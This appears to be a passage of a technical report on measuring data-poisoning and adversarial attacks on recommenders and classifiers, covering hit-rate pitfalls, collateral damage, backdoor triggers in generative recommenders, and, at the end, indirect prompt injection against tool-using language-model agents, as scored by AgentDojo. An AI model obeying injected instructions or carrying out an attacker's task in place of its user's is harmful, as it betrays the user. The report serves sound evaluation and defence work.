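The study bears on which of Liu and Larson's attackers pose the greater threat. Platforms compress and resize uploads, which Wang and colleagues simulated with video compression, rescaling, cropping and JPEG compression. An attack on individual pixels put its videos in the top 500 for 91.5% of targeted users before this processing, but only 0.6% afterwards. Visible edits, such as captions and stickers on the cover or extra hashtags in the title, survived much better, raising the share from 1.5% to 15.2% after processing.

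The edits raised a video by 32.0 percentage points in the ranking, and the same search with random words still raised it by 25.7, so most of that gain did not depend on choosing words that suited the audience. Liu and Larson ran no comparable control for their pasting attack, such as pasting in an unpopular product, so it is hard to know how much of its gain came from the jeans and how much from having a second picture in the photo.

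## How a change in hit rate can mislead

An evaluator can calculate the change in a promoted item's hit rate correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Seven errors are worth checking for, and most are easy to avoid.

### A fiftyfold rise that reached eleven people

Attack papers often summarize a result as a ratio. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* reports that fake accounts put unpopular artists on the music site Last.fm in the lists of more than 50 times as many users. For the attack on Yelp by Fang and colleagues, the ratio was 150. The hit rates behind the ratios show how different the two attacks were:

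| | Last.fm, unpopular artists | Yelp, random items |
|---|---|---|
| Normal users | 701 | 11,534 |
| Fake accounts | 35 | 58 |
| HR@10 of the promoted item | 0.0003 → 0.0161 | 0.0015 → 0.2262 |
| Users with the item in their top ten | 0.2 → 11 | 17 → 2,609 |

The Yelp attack gained about 45 viewers for each fake account. The Last.fm attack needed about three fake accounts to gain one viewer.

A ratio is also unreliable when the starting rate is close to zero. The Last.fm rate of 0.0003 is rounded, so the true value could be anything from 0.00025 to 0.00035, and the ratio anything from 46 to 64. On a MovieLens data set with 943 users, the same attack raised the hit rate for unpopular films from 0 to 0.0206, or about 19 users. That effect is larger than the one on Last.fm, but it can't be expressed as a ratio because the starting rate is zero.

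Subtracting the two rates avoids this problem but hides the starting point. In one pair of tests by Mao and colleagues, the share of targeted users reached rose from 0% to 1.14% for the promoted books and from 5.36% to 6.51% for the promoted films. Both gained a little over one percentage point, but the books started with no audience, while the films' existing audience grew by about a fifth, although some of that growth may be chance.

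Publishing the number of users along with both hit rates lets readers convert the rates into people.

### Movement the list does not show

A hit rate changes only when an item crosses the cut-off N. In the 2026 study of short videos by Wang and colleagues, edits to a new video's cover and title raised its rank for targeted users by an average of 32.0 percentile points, or about 6,300 places in a catalogue of 19,738 videos. Yet the share of those users with the video in their top 500 rose only from 1.5% to 15.2%. Few people scroll through 500 videos in a visit, and a top-ten hit rate might have changed very little.

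Whether the hidden movement matters depends on the platform. The attacker gains by getting into the 500 videos if they are candidates for a second ranking stage, but most of the 6,300 places don't help the attacker if the 500 are the final list. An evaluator can cover both cases by reporting the change in average rank, along with the hit rate at both the length of the list users see and the size of the candidate set.

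At the other end of the scale, a high hit rate leaves little room for a better attack to show its strength. Fang and colleagues compared their attack with an older one, PGA, which was designed to distort predicted ratings. These are the hit rates on Yelp:

| Fake accounts, as a share of users | PGA | Fang and colleagues' attack | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.4% | 4.2 points | 2.9 |
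| 0.5% | 16.2% | 22.6% | 6.4 points | 1.4 |
| 1% | 41.6% | 44.2% | 2.5 points | 1.1 |
| 3% | 49.2% | 54.3% | 5.1 points | 1.1 |
| 5% | 64.4% | 68.1% | 3.7 points | 1.1 |

The new attack's hit rate was almost three times PGA's with few fake accounts and about 6% higher than PGA's with many. The gap in percentage points did not shrink in the same way, so much of the fall in the ratio comes from PGA's rising hit rate. Once PGA reaches 64.4%, even a perfect attack could have a hit rate only 1.55 times as high.

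The ceiling is a worse problem for rates close to 100%. Liu and Larson's insider put its items in 94% of the Tradesy lists, so no other attack could have beaten it by more than six points, even one that took first place every time. Comparisons should therefore use several budgets, including some small enough that no attack comes near the ceiling.

### An average that rises while most items do not

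Researchers usually promote several items and publish the mean hit rate. A mean gain of three points over ten items could come from every item gaining three points, or from one item gaining 30 and the other nine gaining nothing.

*Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, published in 2021, also counts how many of its ten targets rose, which is unusual. The table shows its results for randomly chosen films in the smaller MovieLens data set, with about five fake accounts. In the "random" attack, the fake accounts rated the target and other films chosen at random.

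| Attack | Mean HR@10 | Targets that rose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | |
| Random | 0.0028 | 4 of 10 |
| Bandwagon, which also rates popular films | 0.0030 | 6 of 10 |
| PGA | 0.0032 | 7 of 10 |
| The paper's own attack | 0.0034 | 9 of 10 |

The mean hit rate rose under the random attack, although the hit rates of six of the ten films did not. With about 50 fake accounts, the hit rates of all ten films rose under every attack.

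These counts also need to be compared with chance, because they include any rise, however small. The researchers trained each model 30 times and averaged the results, but the averages still vary a little. If an attack did nothing and each film were as likely to rise as to fall, four or more of the ten would rise 83% of the time, and nine or more only about 1% of the time. The random attack's count is therefore typical of an attack that does nothing, while the paper's own attack almost certainly had an effect. The percentages are approximate because the ten films compete in the same lists, so they do not rise or fall independently. Training a second set of models without an attack would show directly how many films rise by chance.

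The paper also reports the standard deviation of the hit rate across the ten target films, and treats a mean larger than the standard deviation as a sign that an attack works. But this standard deviation measures how much the films differ, and they already differed widely before any attack (the mean was 0.0025 and the standard deviation was 0.0033). The spread of the changes in individual films' hit rates would be more informative.

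When there are too many targets to list, a paper can report a few points of the distribution instead. Wang and colleagues attacked 900 combinations of a video and an audience. On a recommender that also used the video itself as input, the mean gain was 29.2 percentile points, 69% of the combinations gained more than 20 points, and the largest gain was 78 points. The mean therefore does not depend on a few videos with unusually large gains.

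### Significant changes that affect almost nobody

Suppose a seller alters a photo in a shop with 34,000 users. The new photo puts the item in six more lists and removes it from none. A sign test, which considers only the lists that changed, gives the probability that all six would change in the same direction by chance:

2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 0.03

The p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the rise is statistically significant, although it affects only 0.02% of users. Six affected lists are easier to find in an experiment with more users. An attack that works on one user in 5,000 will change about seven lists in a shop with 34,000 users and probably none in a shop with 1,000.

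A significance test over users has a second limitation, which matters for poisoning. It treats the two trained models as fixed. Yu and Ha (2026), in *Back to All-Entity Ranking*, show how much this can change the result. They tested models that predict which item a user will turn to next, and compared one model with a version that also counts the user's earlier visits to each item. On data from online courses, the added component lowered the mean reciprocal rank by 0.0034. They calculated two 95% intervals for this difference:

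- Resampling the test events gave an interval from −0.0061 to −0.0010, which suggests a real loss.
- Comparing three training runs gave an interval from −0.0269 to +0.0200, which is compatible with a loss, a gain or no effect.

The narrow interval fairly describes the particular models that were trained, but anyone who trained them again could easily get the opposite result. A poisoning attack works only through retraining, so its evaluation needs the wider kind of interval. An altered photo doesn't change the model, so an interval over users and photos can be enough if the evaluation concerns only that model.

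Wang and colleagues resampled both training runs and target videos to estimate a 95% interval for the mean gain of 29.2 points. The lower end of the interval was 27.6 points. An evaluator still needs something to compare the interval with, such as the number of extra viewers needed to cover the attack's cost, and should choose it before seeing the results.

### Ranking against a random sample

Scoring a whole catalogue for every user takes time, so many researchers rank the item of interest against a small random sample of other items. Krichene and Rendle, in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation (Extended Abstract)*, a summary of their 2020 paper, demonstrate with a small example that this can reverse a comparison. Three recommenders rank 10,000 items for five users, each of whom wants one item:

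| Recommender | Rank of the wanted item for each user | HR@10, all items | HR@10, 99 random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0 | 1.000 |
| B | 40, 40, 8,437, 9,266, 4,482 | 0 | 0.400 |
| C | 212, 2, 743, 5,342, 1,548 | 0.200 | 0.567 |

Only C puts a wanted item in anybody's top ten, but A gets a perfect score against the sample. An item in 100th place has 99 items above it, and a random sample of 99 contains on average one of them, so the item tends to rank first or second against the sample. Being in the top ten of 100 sampled items is roughly like being in the top 1,000 of the full catalogue.

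The same would happen to a promoted item. An attack that lifted it to 100th place for every user would produce a hit rate of 1.000 against the sample, although the item would not appear in any user's top-ten list. An attack that put it in second place for one user in five could lead to far more sales despite a much lower hit rate.

Drawing more samples of the same size does not correct the error, because it is a bias rather than random noise. Krichene and Rendle also tested real recommenders on MovieLens data, and the worst one ranked best no matter how often they repeated the sampling.

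They propose correcting the rank before calculating the hit rate. If n is the number of items in the catalogue, m the number sampled and r̃ the item's rank in the sample, the corrected rank is

1 + (n − 1)(r̃ − 1)/m

With 99 items sampled from 10,000, the formula converts second place in the sample to 102nd place in the catalogue, so only an item that comes first in its sample counts as a top-ten hit. But an item in 100th place in the catalogue comes first in 37% of samples, because none of the 99 better items is drawn. In the example, the formula gives expected hit rates of about 0.37 for A, 0.27 for B and 0.22 for C, so the order is still wrong.

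The correction did better on the real recommenders, identifying the right order more often than the uncorrected scores did. A more elaborate correction, which balances bias against variance, did better still but needs careful tuning. *On the Theoretical Foundation of Model Comparison and Evaluation for Recommender System* (2024) describes it as the only competitive one of Krichene and Rendle's estimators. Their main advice is to avoid sampling where possible.

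Later researchers have disagreed about whether to repair sampling or give it up. *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* (2022) derives a new estimator, partly because the earlier one did not account for how the number of users affects the variance. *A Case Study on Sampling Strategies for Evaluating Neural Sequential Item Recommendation* (2021) compared newer recommenders on five data sets and, according to Yu and Ha, found that neither uniform sampling nor sampling by popularity consistently put them in the same order as a full ranking.

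Yu and Ha recommend ranking against the full catalogue wherever it is small enough. On listening data from Last.fm, the model CRAFT had a higher mean reciprocal rank than DyGFormer against 20 random items (0.428 to 0.416), but a lower one against the full catalogue (0.064 to 0.081). Sampling does not always mislead, since the order of all six models tested on Reddit data stayed the same.

One reason a change in hit rate can mislead is that the user has usually never interacted with the randomly chosen items ranked against the right answer. A model can then do well just by recognizing items from the user's history. The version of CRAFT that counts earlier visits scored 0.957 when the right answer was a familiar song and the 20 others were new to the user, but 0.059 when the right answer was new and the others were familiar. A cold item is new to everyone, so the mix of familiar and new items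 in the sample could greatly affect its measured rank.

Yu and Ha's full ranking took about five milliseconds per test event for catalogues of up to 1,000 items, compared with 0.14 milliseconds for about 20 items. With a catalogue of millions, an evaluator may have to sample. The evaluator should then publish the sample size and sampling method, and check some of the results against a full ranking.

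Ranking a limited set of candidates can be valid. Liu and Larson took their candidates from a first-stage model, as a real platform would.

### A rise for the wrong reason

A higher hit rate shows that an attack worked, but not which part of it was responsible. Fang and colleagues' main idea was to design the fake accounts around the 400 normal users with the most influence on the promoted item's predicted ratings. This attack produced the paper's best-known result, a 150-fold rise in hit rate on Yelp, to 0.2262. A version that used all normal users reached 0.2304, so selecting the influential users contributed nothing to that rise. Selecting them helped in the other nine comparisons, by at most 1.9 percentage points.

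Wang and colleagues tested more thoroughly why a hit rate rises. Using data on 100,000 users of a short-video platform, they removed all interactions with 1,000 videos from the training data so that those videos would be new to the recommender, and picked 300 of them as targets. They tried to promote each target to three audiences whose interests were unrelated to it: fans of games, of anime, and of film and television. For example, they might promote a cooking video to gamers.

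The attacker could change the cover and the title but not the video. The possible edits were a caption, a sticker cut from a popular cover, new colours, a crop and three extra hashtags. A language model wrote the captions, based on titles that were popular with the target audience. For each video and audience, the attack proceeded in four steps:

1. It generated 120 random combinations of edits.
2. It put each one through four simulated uploads and measured the video's average rank among 500 users from the target audience.
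3. It took the best combination and used 80 more measurements to adjust details such as the position, size and colour of the caption.
4. It measured the final result on 1,000 other users from the same audience, with new simulated uploads.

The natural explanation for a rise is that the edits made a cooking video look like a gaming video. Wang and colleagues checked this in two ways. First, they repeated the whole search with random words in place of the captions and hashtags. Second, they measured how far the original attack moved the video among 1,000 users outside the three target audiences. They did so for recommenders built on SigLIP and CLIP, two networks that produce comparable embeddings for images and text, and for a hybrid that also learns from interactions with older videos. The table shows the gains in percentile points:

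| | SigLIP | CLIP | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, target audience | 32.0 | 34.3 | 19.3 |
| Random words, target audience | 25.7 | 26.3 | 12.2 |
| Attack, other users | 25.6 | 26.2 | 9.3 |

With SigLIP, random words produced 80% of the gain, and the video rose almost as much for users the attack did not target. Wang and colleagues conclude that the search mostly finds visible edits that the recommender scores too highly for all users. Ordinary improvements to the cover image produced no gain, so better-looking covers alone don't explain the effect.

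Each check covers a weakness of the other. The random-word search replaced only the words and still picked the edits that worked best on the target audience, so some of its 25.7 points could come from targeting. The gain among other users avoids that problem, but it would also include any general appeal of gaming captions. The two checks agree closely for SigLIP and CLIP but not for the hybrid, where the random words suggest that 37% of the gain depended on the meaning of the text, whereas 52% was specific to the target audience.

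If the attack worked by imitating gaming videos, the platform could defend against it by looking for covers that don't match their videos. But that check would miss many edits that work with meaningless words. The video also rises in other users' rankings, and a hit rate limited to the target audience leaves out this collateral damage.

The size of the rise can also depend on whether the evaluator measures it before or after upload. The pixel attack's reach fell from 91.5% to 0.6% after the simulated upload. It would have looked far stronger than the visible edits if Wang and colleagues had measured it only on the attacker's original files, which a platform would never rank in that form.

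A fall in hit rate can also have the wrong cause. One model that Wang and colleagues trained to resist the attack learned to rank any edited video lower. This looks like a perfect defence if only attacks are measured, but videos from honest creators who repeated their own title on the cover also dropped by almost 40 percentile points.

### Equal gains and unequal damage

Even a rise that survives all these checks says nothing about ordinary items. Imagine a shop with 10,000 users and lists of ten items. Without an attack, the promoted item is in 50 lists, and 1,200 users have the item they want in their list, 80 of them in tenth place. One seller alters a product photo, and another plants fake purchases:

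| | Altered photo | Fake purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Lists with the promoted item | 50 → 850 | 50 → 850 |
| Change in the promoted item's hit rate | +8.0 points | +8.0 points |
| Users with the item they want in their list | 1,200 → 1,194 | 1,200 → 900 |
| Change in the hit rate of wanted items | −0.06 points | −3.0 points |

If a paper published only the second row, the attacks would appear equal. With the altered photo, six users lose the item they wanted, which is about what displacement should cause if the promoted item enters lists at random (8% of the 80 items in tenth place). With the fake purchases, 300 users lose theirs. One promoted item can displace at most the 80 items in tenth place, so at least 220 of those losses must come from damage to the model.

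The difference would matter to the shop, though it might not matter to the two sellers. The shop could undo the first attack by removing one photo. After the second, it would have to find the fake purchases and retrain the model, and until then a quarter of the users it had served well would get worse lists.

### What to publish with a hit rate

A report on an attack should state:

- the promoted item's hit rate with and without the attack, the number of users counted and the number of fake accounts or altered items;
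- the list length N, the reason for choosing it, and how far the item moved outside the list;
- the result for each promoted item, or the number that rose and the number that would rise by chance;
- an interval that covers different training runs and targets, and the smallest gain that would matter in practice;
- whether the item competed with the full catalogue, a first stage's candidates or a random sample, and how large that set was;
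- the gain from a control without the supposed mechanism, and the gain among users the attack did not target, both measured after the platform's normal processing;
- the change in the hit rate of ordinary items, from the same models and the same lists.

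## Attacks through training data: target damage and collateral damage

Poisoning changes the model for everybody, so an attacker who cares about only a few inputs has to limit how much the attack affects the rest. Papers on poisoned classifiers therefore often report two figures, one for the attacker's chosen inputs and one for all others. Papers on recommenders have begun to do the same, but moving one item up a ranking pushes others down, which makes the second figure harder to interpret.

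### Damage inside and outside a chosen group

A subpopulation attack makes a classifier fail on one group of inputs, such as faces of a certain age, while it keeps working on the rest. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020), the attacker picks the group by a known feature or by clustering similar inputs, then adds mislabeled copies of examples from the group to the training data. If the group differs enough from other inputs, the model learns the wrong label for it without changing much elsewhere.

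Count an error as 1 when the model mislabels an input and 0 when it does not. The two measures are then

target damage = average of (error after poisoning − error before), over inputs in the group

collateral damage = the same average, over inputs outside the group

Both averages use test inputs that the attacker has never seen. In this report, target damage is a loss of integrity and collateral damage is a loss of availability.

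In one experiment, researchers clustered CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, into 100 groups. To attack a group, they added about as many mislabelled photos to a large network's training data as the group had members. Accuracy fell by an average of 61.6 percentage points in the five worst-affected groups and by 1.3 points outside the targeted group.

The attack looks more precise in these percentages than in counts of errors, because the groups were tiny. If they were as common among the 10,000 test photos as in the attacker's own data, each group had about 72 test photos, and the attack caused about 45 new errors in it. A loss of 1.3 points on the other 9,900 or so photos is about 130 new errors, almost three times as many as inside the group. The percentages matter more to the attacker, whose whole purpose may be to cause those 45 errors in one small group. Someone running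 the classifier for the general public would also want the counts.

Part of the collateral damage may come from retraining rather than the poison. When Jagielski and colleagues attacked a classifier of film reviews, its accuracy outside the targeted group rose by 0.29 points in one version and fell by 0.53 in another. Gains also cancel losses under this definition. If poisoning makes the model misclassify 30 of 1,000 ordinary inputs that it previously got right, but corrects its answers on 25 others, the collateral damage is only 0.5%.

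One attack on income predictions from census data targeted Black women whose education ended with high school. After the researchers added two false records for each member of this group, accuracy for the group fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. Collateral damage excludes these women by definition, so it can be low even when an attack unfairly harms many people.

### The performance drop ratio

An attacker may want to change the verdict on a single input, for instance to get one malicious app past a detector. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, measure the side effects of such attacks with the performance drop ratio:

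PDR = performance of the poisoned model / performance of the clean model

A ratio of 1 means no change, 0.9 means the model lost a tenth of its performance, and anything above 1 is an improvement. A high ratio is good for other users and for an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed. The name misleadingly suggests that a higher ratio means more damage, and the paper itself once warns of a "large" ratio where it must mean a large drop.

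The researchers tested their attack, StingRay, on four systems. They measured performance by accuracy for the photo classifier and by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases found, for the others.

| System | Attacks that succeeded | Poisoned examples per attack | PDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo classifier | 70% | 16 | 0.97 |
| Android malware detector | 50% | 77 | 0.99 |
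| Predictor of software exploits | 6% | 7 | 1.00 |
| Predictor of data breaches | 34% | 18 | 0.98 |

The exploit predictor has the best ratio mainly because the attack hardly worked on it, so the ratio means little without the success rate.

For the photo classifier, a ratio of 0.97 means that accuracy fell by 2.3 percentage points from the clean model's 78% or so. That is some 230 extra errors in 10,000 photos, from an attack aimed at one photo. Suciu and colleagues traced the loss to photos that resembled the target and received the same wrong label. Averaging over all photos makes this concentrated damage look small.

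The stated reason for using a ratio is that an attacker must keep the drop smaller when the classifier makes few errors. But a fixed limit on the ratio allows a larger drop when the classifier is more accurate. At a PDR of 0.95, a classifier with 98% accuracy falls to 93.1%, so its errors more than triple, from 2% to 6.9%. One with 60% accuracy falls to 57%, and its errors rise only from 40% to 43%. Comparing error rates instead of accuracies would match this reasoning better.

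The ratio also has to be measured on the victim's model. An attacker without access to that model can only estimate the damage on a substitute, and the estimate can be far off. In one malware test, an attacker with 851 apps to train on would have expected a ratio of 0.67, but the detector's actual ratio was 0.99.

### Why a filter that checks accuracy misses these attacks

The Berkeley group's spam defence, Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), rejects any new example that makes the model less accurate, but it missed most of the focused attacks.

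A defence that rejects training examples for reducing accuracy works only if each bad example does visible harm by itself, as a dictionary-attack email does. In the CIFAR-10 attack, about 180 mislabelled photos caused about 175 errors among 10,000 test photos, counting errors both inside and outside the targeted group. If each poisoned photo contributed equally, removing one would change accuracy by about 0.01 percentage points. Honest examples can easily have effects of that size, so a threshold low enough to catch the poisoned photos would also reject many honest ones.

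An attack on a single input is even harder to detect, because the target may not be in the defender's test set, and if it is, it is one input among thousands. StingRay makes detection harder still by running a similar check in advance and discarding any poisoned example that does too much harm. Suciu and colleagues tried a version of RONI on 97 successful attacks on the malware detector, and it identified none of the poisoned apps.

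They also built a variant that checks each training example's effect on the target instead of on overall accuracy. It reversed 15% of the malware attacks. Poisoned examples that work only in combination can escape this check too. The defender must also already know which input the model got wrong, so the check is more useful for investigating an incident than for preventing one.

### Backdoors and the accuracy on clean inputs

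In a backdoor attack, the chosen inputs are those that carry a hidden pattern, called the trigger. Researchers usually report both the attack's success rate on inputs with the trigger and the model's accuracy on clean inputs. Jagielski and colleagues also apply the terms target damage and collateral damage to backdoors. Target damage is the attack's effect on how the model handles ordinary inputs once the attacker adds the trigger, and collateral damage is its effect on how the model handles them without the trigger.

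The success rate should count only the misclassifications that the backdoor causes. Suppose the attacker wants the model to label every photo with a small yellow square as a cat, and 1,000 of the 10,000 test photos already show cats. Those 1,000 should not count, because the clean model would call most of them cats anyway. The clean model might also mistake 2% of the other 9,000 for cats once the square covers part of the picture. If the poisoned model labels 95% of those 9,000 as cats, the backdoor accounts for 93 percentage points.

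Clean accuracy can also miss collateral damage. Some backdoors use a natural feature as the trigger, such as the reflection of light in a window. People whose photos happen to contain such a reflection will then get wrong answers even though nobody is attacking them. Accuracy on a clean test set with few reflections will barely drop, so an evaluator should look for inputs that contain the trigger by accident and test them separately.

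### Three objectives for an attack on a recommender

Li and colleagues wrote both kinds of harm into what the attacker tries to maximize. Their recommenders predict the rating that each user would give each item. Let s(u, i) be the prediction without the attack and s′(u, i) the prediction after fake users have entered the training data. The attacker can choose among three objectives:

- **Availability:** A = Σ [s′(u, i) − s(u, i)]², added up over all pairs in which the user has not rated the item.
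- **Integrity:** I = Σ w(i) s′(u, i), added up over all users and the items the attacker has chosen. The weight w(i) is positive for an item to promote and negative for one to demote.
- **Hybrid:** H = μ₁A + μ₂I, where μ₁ and μ₂ set how much each aim counts.

The weight μ₁ can be negative, in which case the attacker loses points for every prediction that changes. This models someone who wants to promote an item and leave what the paper calls a "light trace".

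The experiments used MovieLens data with 20 million ratings of 27,000 films by 138,000 users, on a scale shifted to run from −2 to 2. The attacker's chosen item was one film with an average predicted rating of around 0.8. For each setting, the researchers increased the share of fake users and plotted one outcome:

| μ₁ | μ₂ | What the attacker wants | Outcome plotted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Disturb the predictions | Typical change in predictions |
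| 1 | −1 | Disturb them and demote the film | Typical change in predictions |
| 0 | 1 | Promote the film | The film's average rating |
| −1 | 1 | Promote it and leave little trace | The film's average rating |

The typical change is the root mean square of s′ − s over the unrated pairs. Also trying to demote the film made this change slightly smaller. In all settings, optimized fake users achieved more than fake users with random ratings. The strongest version of the attack randomly chose which films to rate, and a statistical test could tell its accounts from real ones. A version that imitated real users did slightly less damage but passed the same test.

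So each of the two mixed attacks was judged on only one of its aims. The plots for the last setting can show that the prediction for the film rose, but not whether the other predictions stayed the same, which was the purpose of the negative weight.

### What the availability term counts

The sum A includes the promoted film because most users have not rated it. In the last setting, the objective therefore penalizes the attacker for the promotion itself. The film's weight was 2, so raising one user's prediction by d adds 2d to the objective and subtracts d². The net gain is greatest at d = 1 and becomes negative above d = 2, even if no other prediction changes. Leaving the chosen items out of A would remove this conflict, and A would then measure only the harm to ordinary items.

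The two terms also differ greatly in size. Raising the film's predicted rating by one point for all 138,000 users adds 276,000 to the integrity term. Changing each of the roughly 3.7 billion user-film predictions by 0.01, too little for anyone to notice, adds about 370,000 to A. With weights of 1 and −1, the attacker would give up the promotion to avoid that change. Dividing each term by the number of predictions it covers would make the weights easier to interpret.

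Even without these problems, A measures change, not harm. If an attack adds 0.5 to all of one user's predictions, that user sees the same list, but A grows by 27,000 × 0.25 = 6,750. If an attack changes the prediction for a single film by 0.02, and that pushes the film the user wanted from fifth place to sixth, A grows by 0.0004. A also grows when an attack moves a prediction closer to the user's true opinion.

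A sum-of-squares term is useful inside an attack because the optimization calculates how a small change in the fake ratings affects the objective. The sum of squares changes smoothly with the ratings, whereas a hit rate stays constant until an item crosses the cut-off. An evaluator doesn't need a smooth measure and can count the users who lost an item they wanted.

### Promoting one, three and five items

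Recent papers do count such users. Guan and colleagues published the hit rate of wanted items beside the exposure of the promoted ones for every test of VENOMREC, the attack that plants altered reviews and pictures. Their tests on Amazon clothing data covered three promoted items as well as the one and five compared earlier, all with the same number of fake contributors:

| Promoted items | Share of top-20 lists with each, on average | Places taken per list | Hit rate of wanted items, top 20 | Hit rate of wanted items, top five |
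|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.3421 | 0.1439 |
| 1 | 0.7170 | 0.72 | 0.3377 | 0.1402 |
| 3 | 0.2904 | 0.87 | 0.3364 | 0.1467 |
| 5 | 0.1303 | 0.65 | 0.3338 | 0.1403 |

The number of places taken is the number of promoted items multiplied by their average share. Three promoted items took the most places and five took the fewest, but the top-20 hit rate fell most with five. The top-5 hit rate was higher with three promoted items than with no attack.

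With three promoted items, Shadowcast, an earlier attack on models that combine images and text, had a top-five hit rate of 0.1469, almost the same as this attack's, although each Shadowcast item reached only 0.2% of the top-five lists. Something the two three-item tests had in common, perhaps the training run, probably explains the rise better than either attack does. If so, differences of 0.003 in this column are little evidence that an attack harmed or improved the recommendations.

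The paper describes recommendation quality as "comparable" to that of the clean model on all its data sets, but on the toys data the top-20 hit rate fell from 0.3462 to 0.3197. At that rate, about 500 of the 19,412 users no longer see the item they wanted. Displacement could account for the whole loss in the top five on this data set, but not in the top 20, where one promoted item can remove only the hits in 20th place. Places 11 to 20 each contributed an average of 0.0122 to the hit rate, less than half of the 0.0265 drop.

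In the same test, models hit by the three attacks that only plant fake interactions lost between 0.023 and 0.027, although these attacks put their target in at most 9% of the lists. Models hit by the four attacks that only edit text ended within 0.003 of the clean model. The loss therefore seems to be associated with the planted histories rather than with successful promotion. That would make it model damage, unless the models with planted histories happened to share a poor training run. With a different style of prompt, the VENOMREC loss was only 0.007.

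Sometimes the loss is implausibly small. In tests on DiffMM, a recommender of an older type, Shadowcast put its target in 55% of the top-20 lists for clothing. Without the attack, each of places 11 to 20 held the wanted item for 1.28% of users. If the target had entered lists at random, about 280 of the 39,387 users should have lost their wanted item from the top 20. Instead, the hit rate rose from 0.4738 to 0.4739. The hit rates for the top five and top ten also changed by no more than 0.0001.

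A retrained model could make up for displacement by chance, but it is unlikely to do so this exactly at three different cut-offs. A simpler explanation is that the exposure and the hit rate come from different lists. For example, the evaluation may rank the wanted item against candidates that do not include the promoted one. The hit rate would then measure how well the model still predicts what users like, but it would not measure displacement. The paper does not describe how the lists for this comparison were built.

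### Promotion that depends on a trigger

A recommender can also have a backdoor. *AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on generative recommenders, which give each item a short code and predict the next item by generating its code piece by piece, as a chatbot generates text. The attacker plants fake histories that end with a popular item, the trigger, followed by the item to promote. After retraining, users who have just interacted with the trigger tend to see the promoted item.

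The trigger accounts for most of the attack's effect. On Amazon data for industrial supplies, fake histories of random items followed by the target made up 1% of the training data and raised the target's top-ten hit rate by 0.1 points. Inserting the trigger before the target increased the rise to 43.3 points. Also choosing the earlier items carefully, which is the paper's own contribution, increased it to 52.4 points.

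These figures compare the clean and poisoned models on the same inputs, real histories that the researchers cut off at the trigger.

To measure availability, they calculated how often the recommendations included the item each user actually chose next, using only histories that do not end with a trigger. They describe this hit rate as stable on two data sets, with a minor drop on the third, and conclude that the attack largely preserves recommendation quality.

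That conclusion holds at most for the users in the test, which excludes those most exposed to the attack. At the smaller dose of 0.5%, the attack raised the target's top-ten hit rate on industrial supplies by 36.7 points among users who had just interacted with a trigger, so the target displaced an ordinary item in more than a third of their lists. The fake histories also train the model to predict the target after the trigger, which makes it less likely to predict what people really buy next. Displacement and model damage should therefore both be worst for these users. Many users could be affected, because the triggers were among the 20 most popular items in each data set.

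Suppose a shop has 10,000 users, 500 of whom have just bought the trigger. Without the attack, 60 of the 500 have the item they want in their top ten recommendations. The attack removes it from the list for 15 of those 60. This group loses a quarter of its successful recommendations, but the hit rate for the other 9,500 users does not change.

The missing figure would be easy to obtain. The researchers cut real histories off at the trigger, so they know which item each user chose next. They replaced that item with the attacker's target to measure promotion. They could measure the harm by looking for the original item in the same lists.

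Zhang and colleagues also point out that the benign hit rate would not reveal whether the promoted item rises for users who never touched the trigger. The rate measures how well the lists suit users, not how often the item appears in them. Their data include a separate set of histories without the trigger for checking this.

### When a table supports a claim of preserved utility

The claim that an attack preserved utility means that the loss is smaller than some amount that matters. Two similar hit rates are not enough to establish this. A significance test that finds no difference is not enough either, because small and noisy experiments are the least likely to find one.

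Suppose a shop with 20,000 users has a hit rate of 0.340 with a clean model and 0.337 with a poisoned one, and retraining on the same data changes the hit rate with a standard deviation of 0.003. With one model of each kind, the 95% interval for the effect of the attack runs from a loss of 0.011 to a gain of 0.005. The attack might have left 220 users without the item they wanted or harmed nobody.

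With ten models of each kind and the same averages, the interval runs from a loss of 0.0056 to a loss of 0.0004, or about 110 to 10 users. An operator who had decided in advance to tolerate a loss of up to 120 users could now accept the claim, even though the same data show that the attack did some harm. The tables for VENOMREC give one value for each model and no spread between training runs, so they support only the weaker claim that the attack did not wreck the recommender.

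## Separate scores for language models that retrieve documents and use tools

A top-N list has a fixed number of places, so promoting one item always displaces another. A language model that answers questions or carries out tasks has no such limit, so in a single run it can do what both the attacker and the user want, or fail them both. An evaluator therefore has to check separately whether the model did what the attacker wanted and whether it did what the user wanted.

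### What counts as a violation in generative AI

The NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues defines integrity and availability violations in much the same way for generative systems as for predictive ones. It also adds a category for generative AI, misuse enablement, in which someone gets around the owner's restrictions on what the system may produce.

Many attacks on these systems use indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page, email or document that the model will read. It works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. The attacker is a third party, and the victim is often the user. NIST lists harms of both kinds:

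| Availability | Integrity |
|---|---|
| The model does a slow background task before it answers | The model summarizes a source falsely |
| The model stops using a tool, such as web search | The model gives an answer the attacker chose, or hides a source |
| The output comes back empty or in a form that breaks other software | An agent carries out the attacker's task |

An agent is a system in which a language model uses tools, such as an email program or a payment service, to complete a task. NIST notes that a hijacked agent may do the attacker's task instead of the user's or in addition to it. Both cases violate integrity, but the user loses the service only if the agent drops the original task.

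### AgentDojo's three scores

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built a benchmark that scores both outcomes. It has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Pairing these tasks with attacker goals gives 629 test cases. A program checks the results, because an injection that fools the agent might also fool a language model acting as judge. The benchmark reports three scores:

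- **Benign utility** is the share of user tasks that the agent completes without an attack.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of cases in which the agent completes the user's task with no harmful side effects. The researchers interpret it as a form of robustness to denial of service.
- **Targeted attack success rate** is the share of cases in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal.

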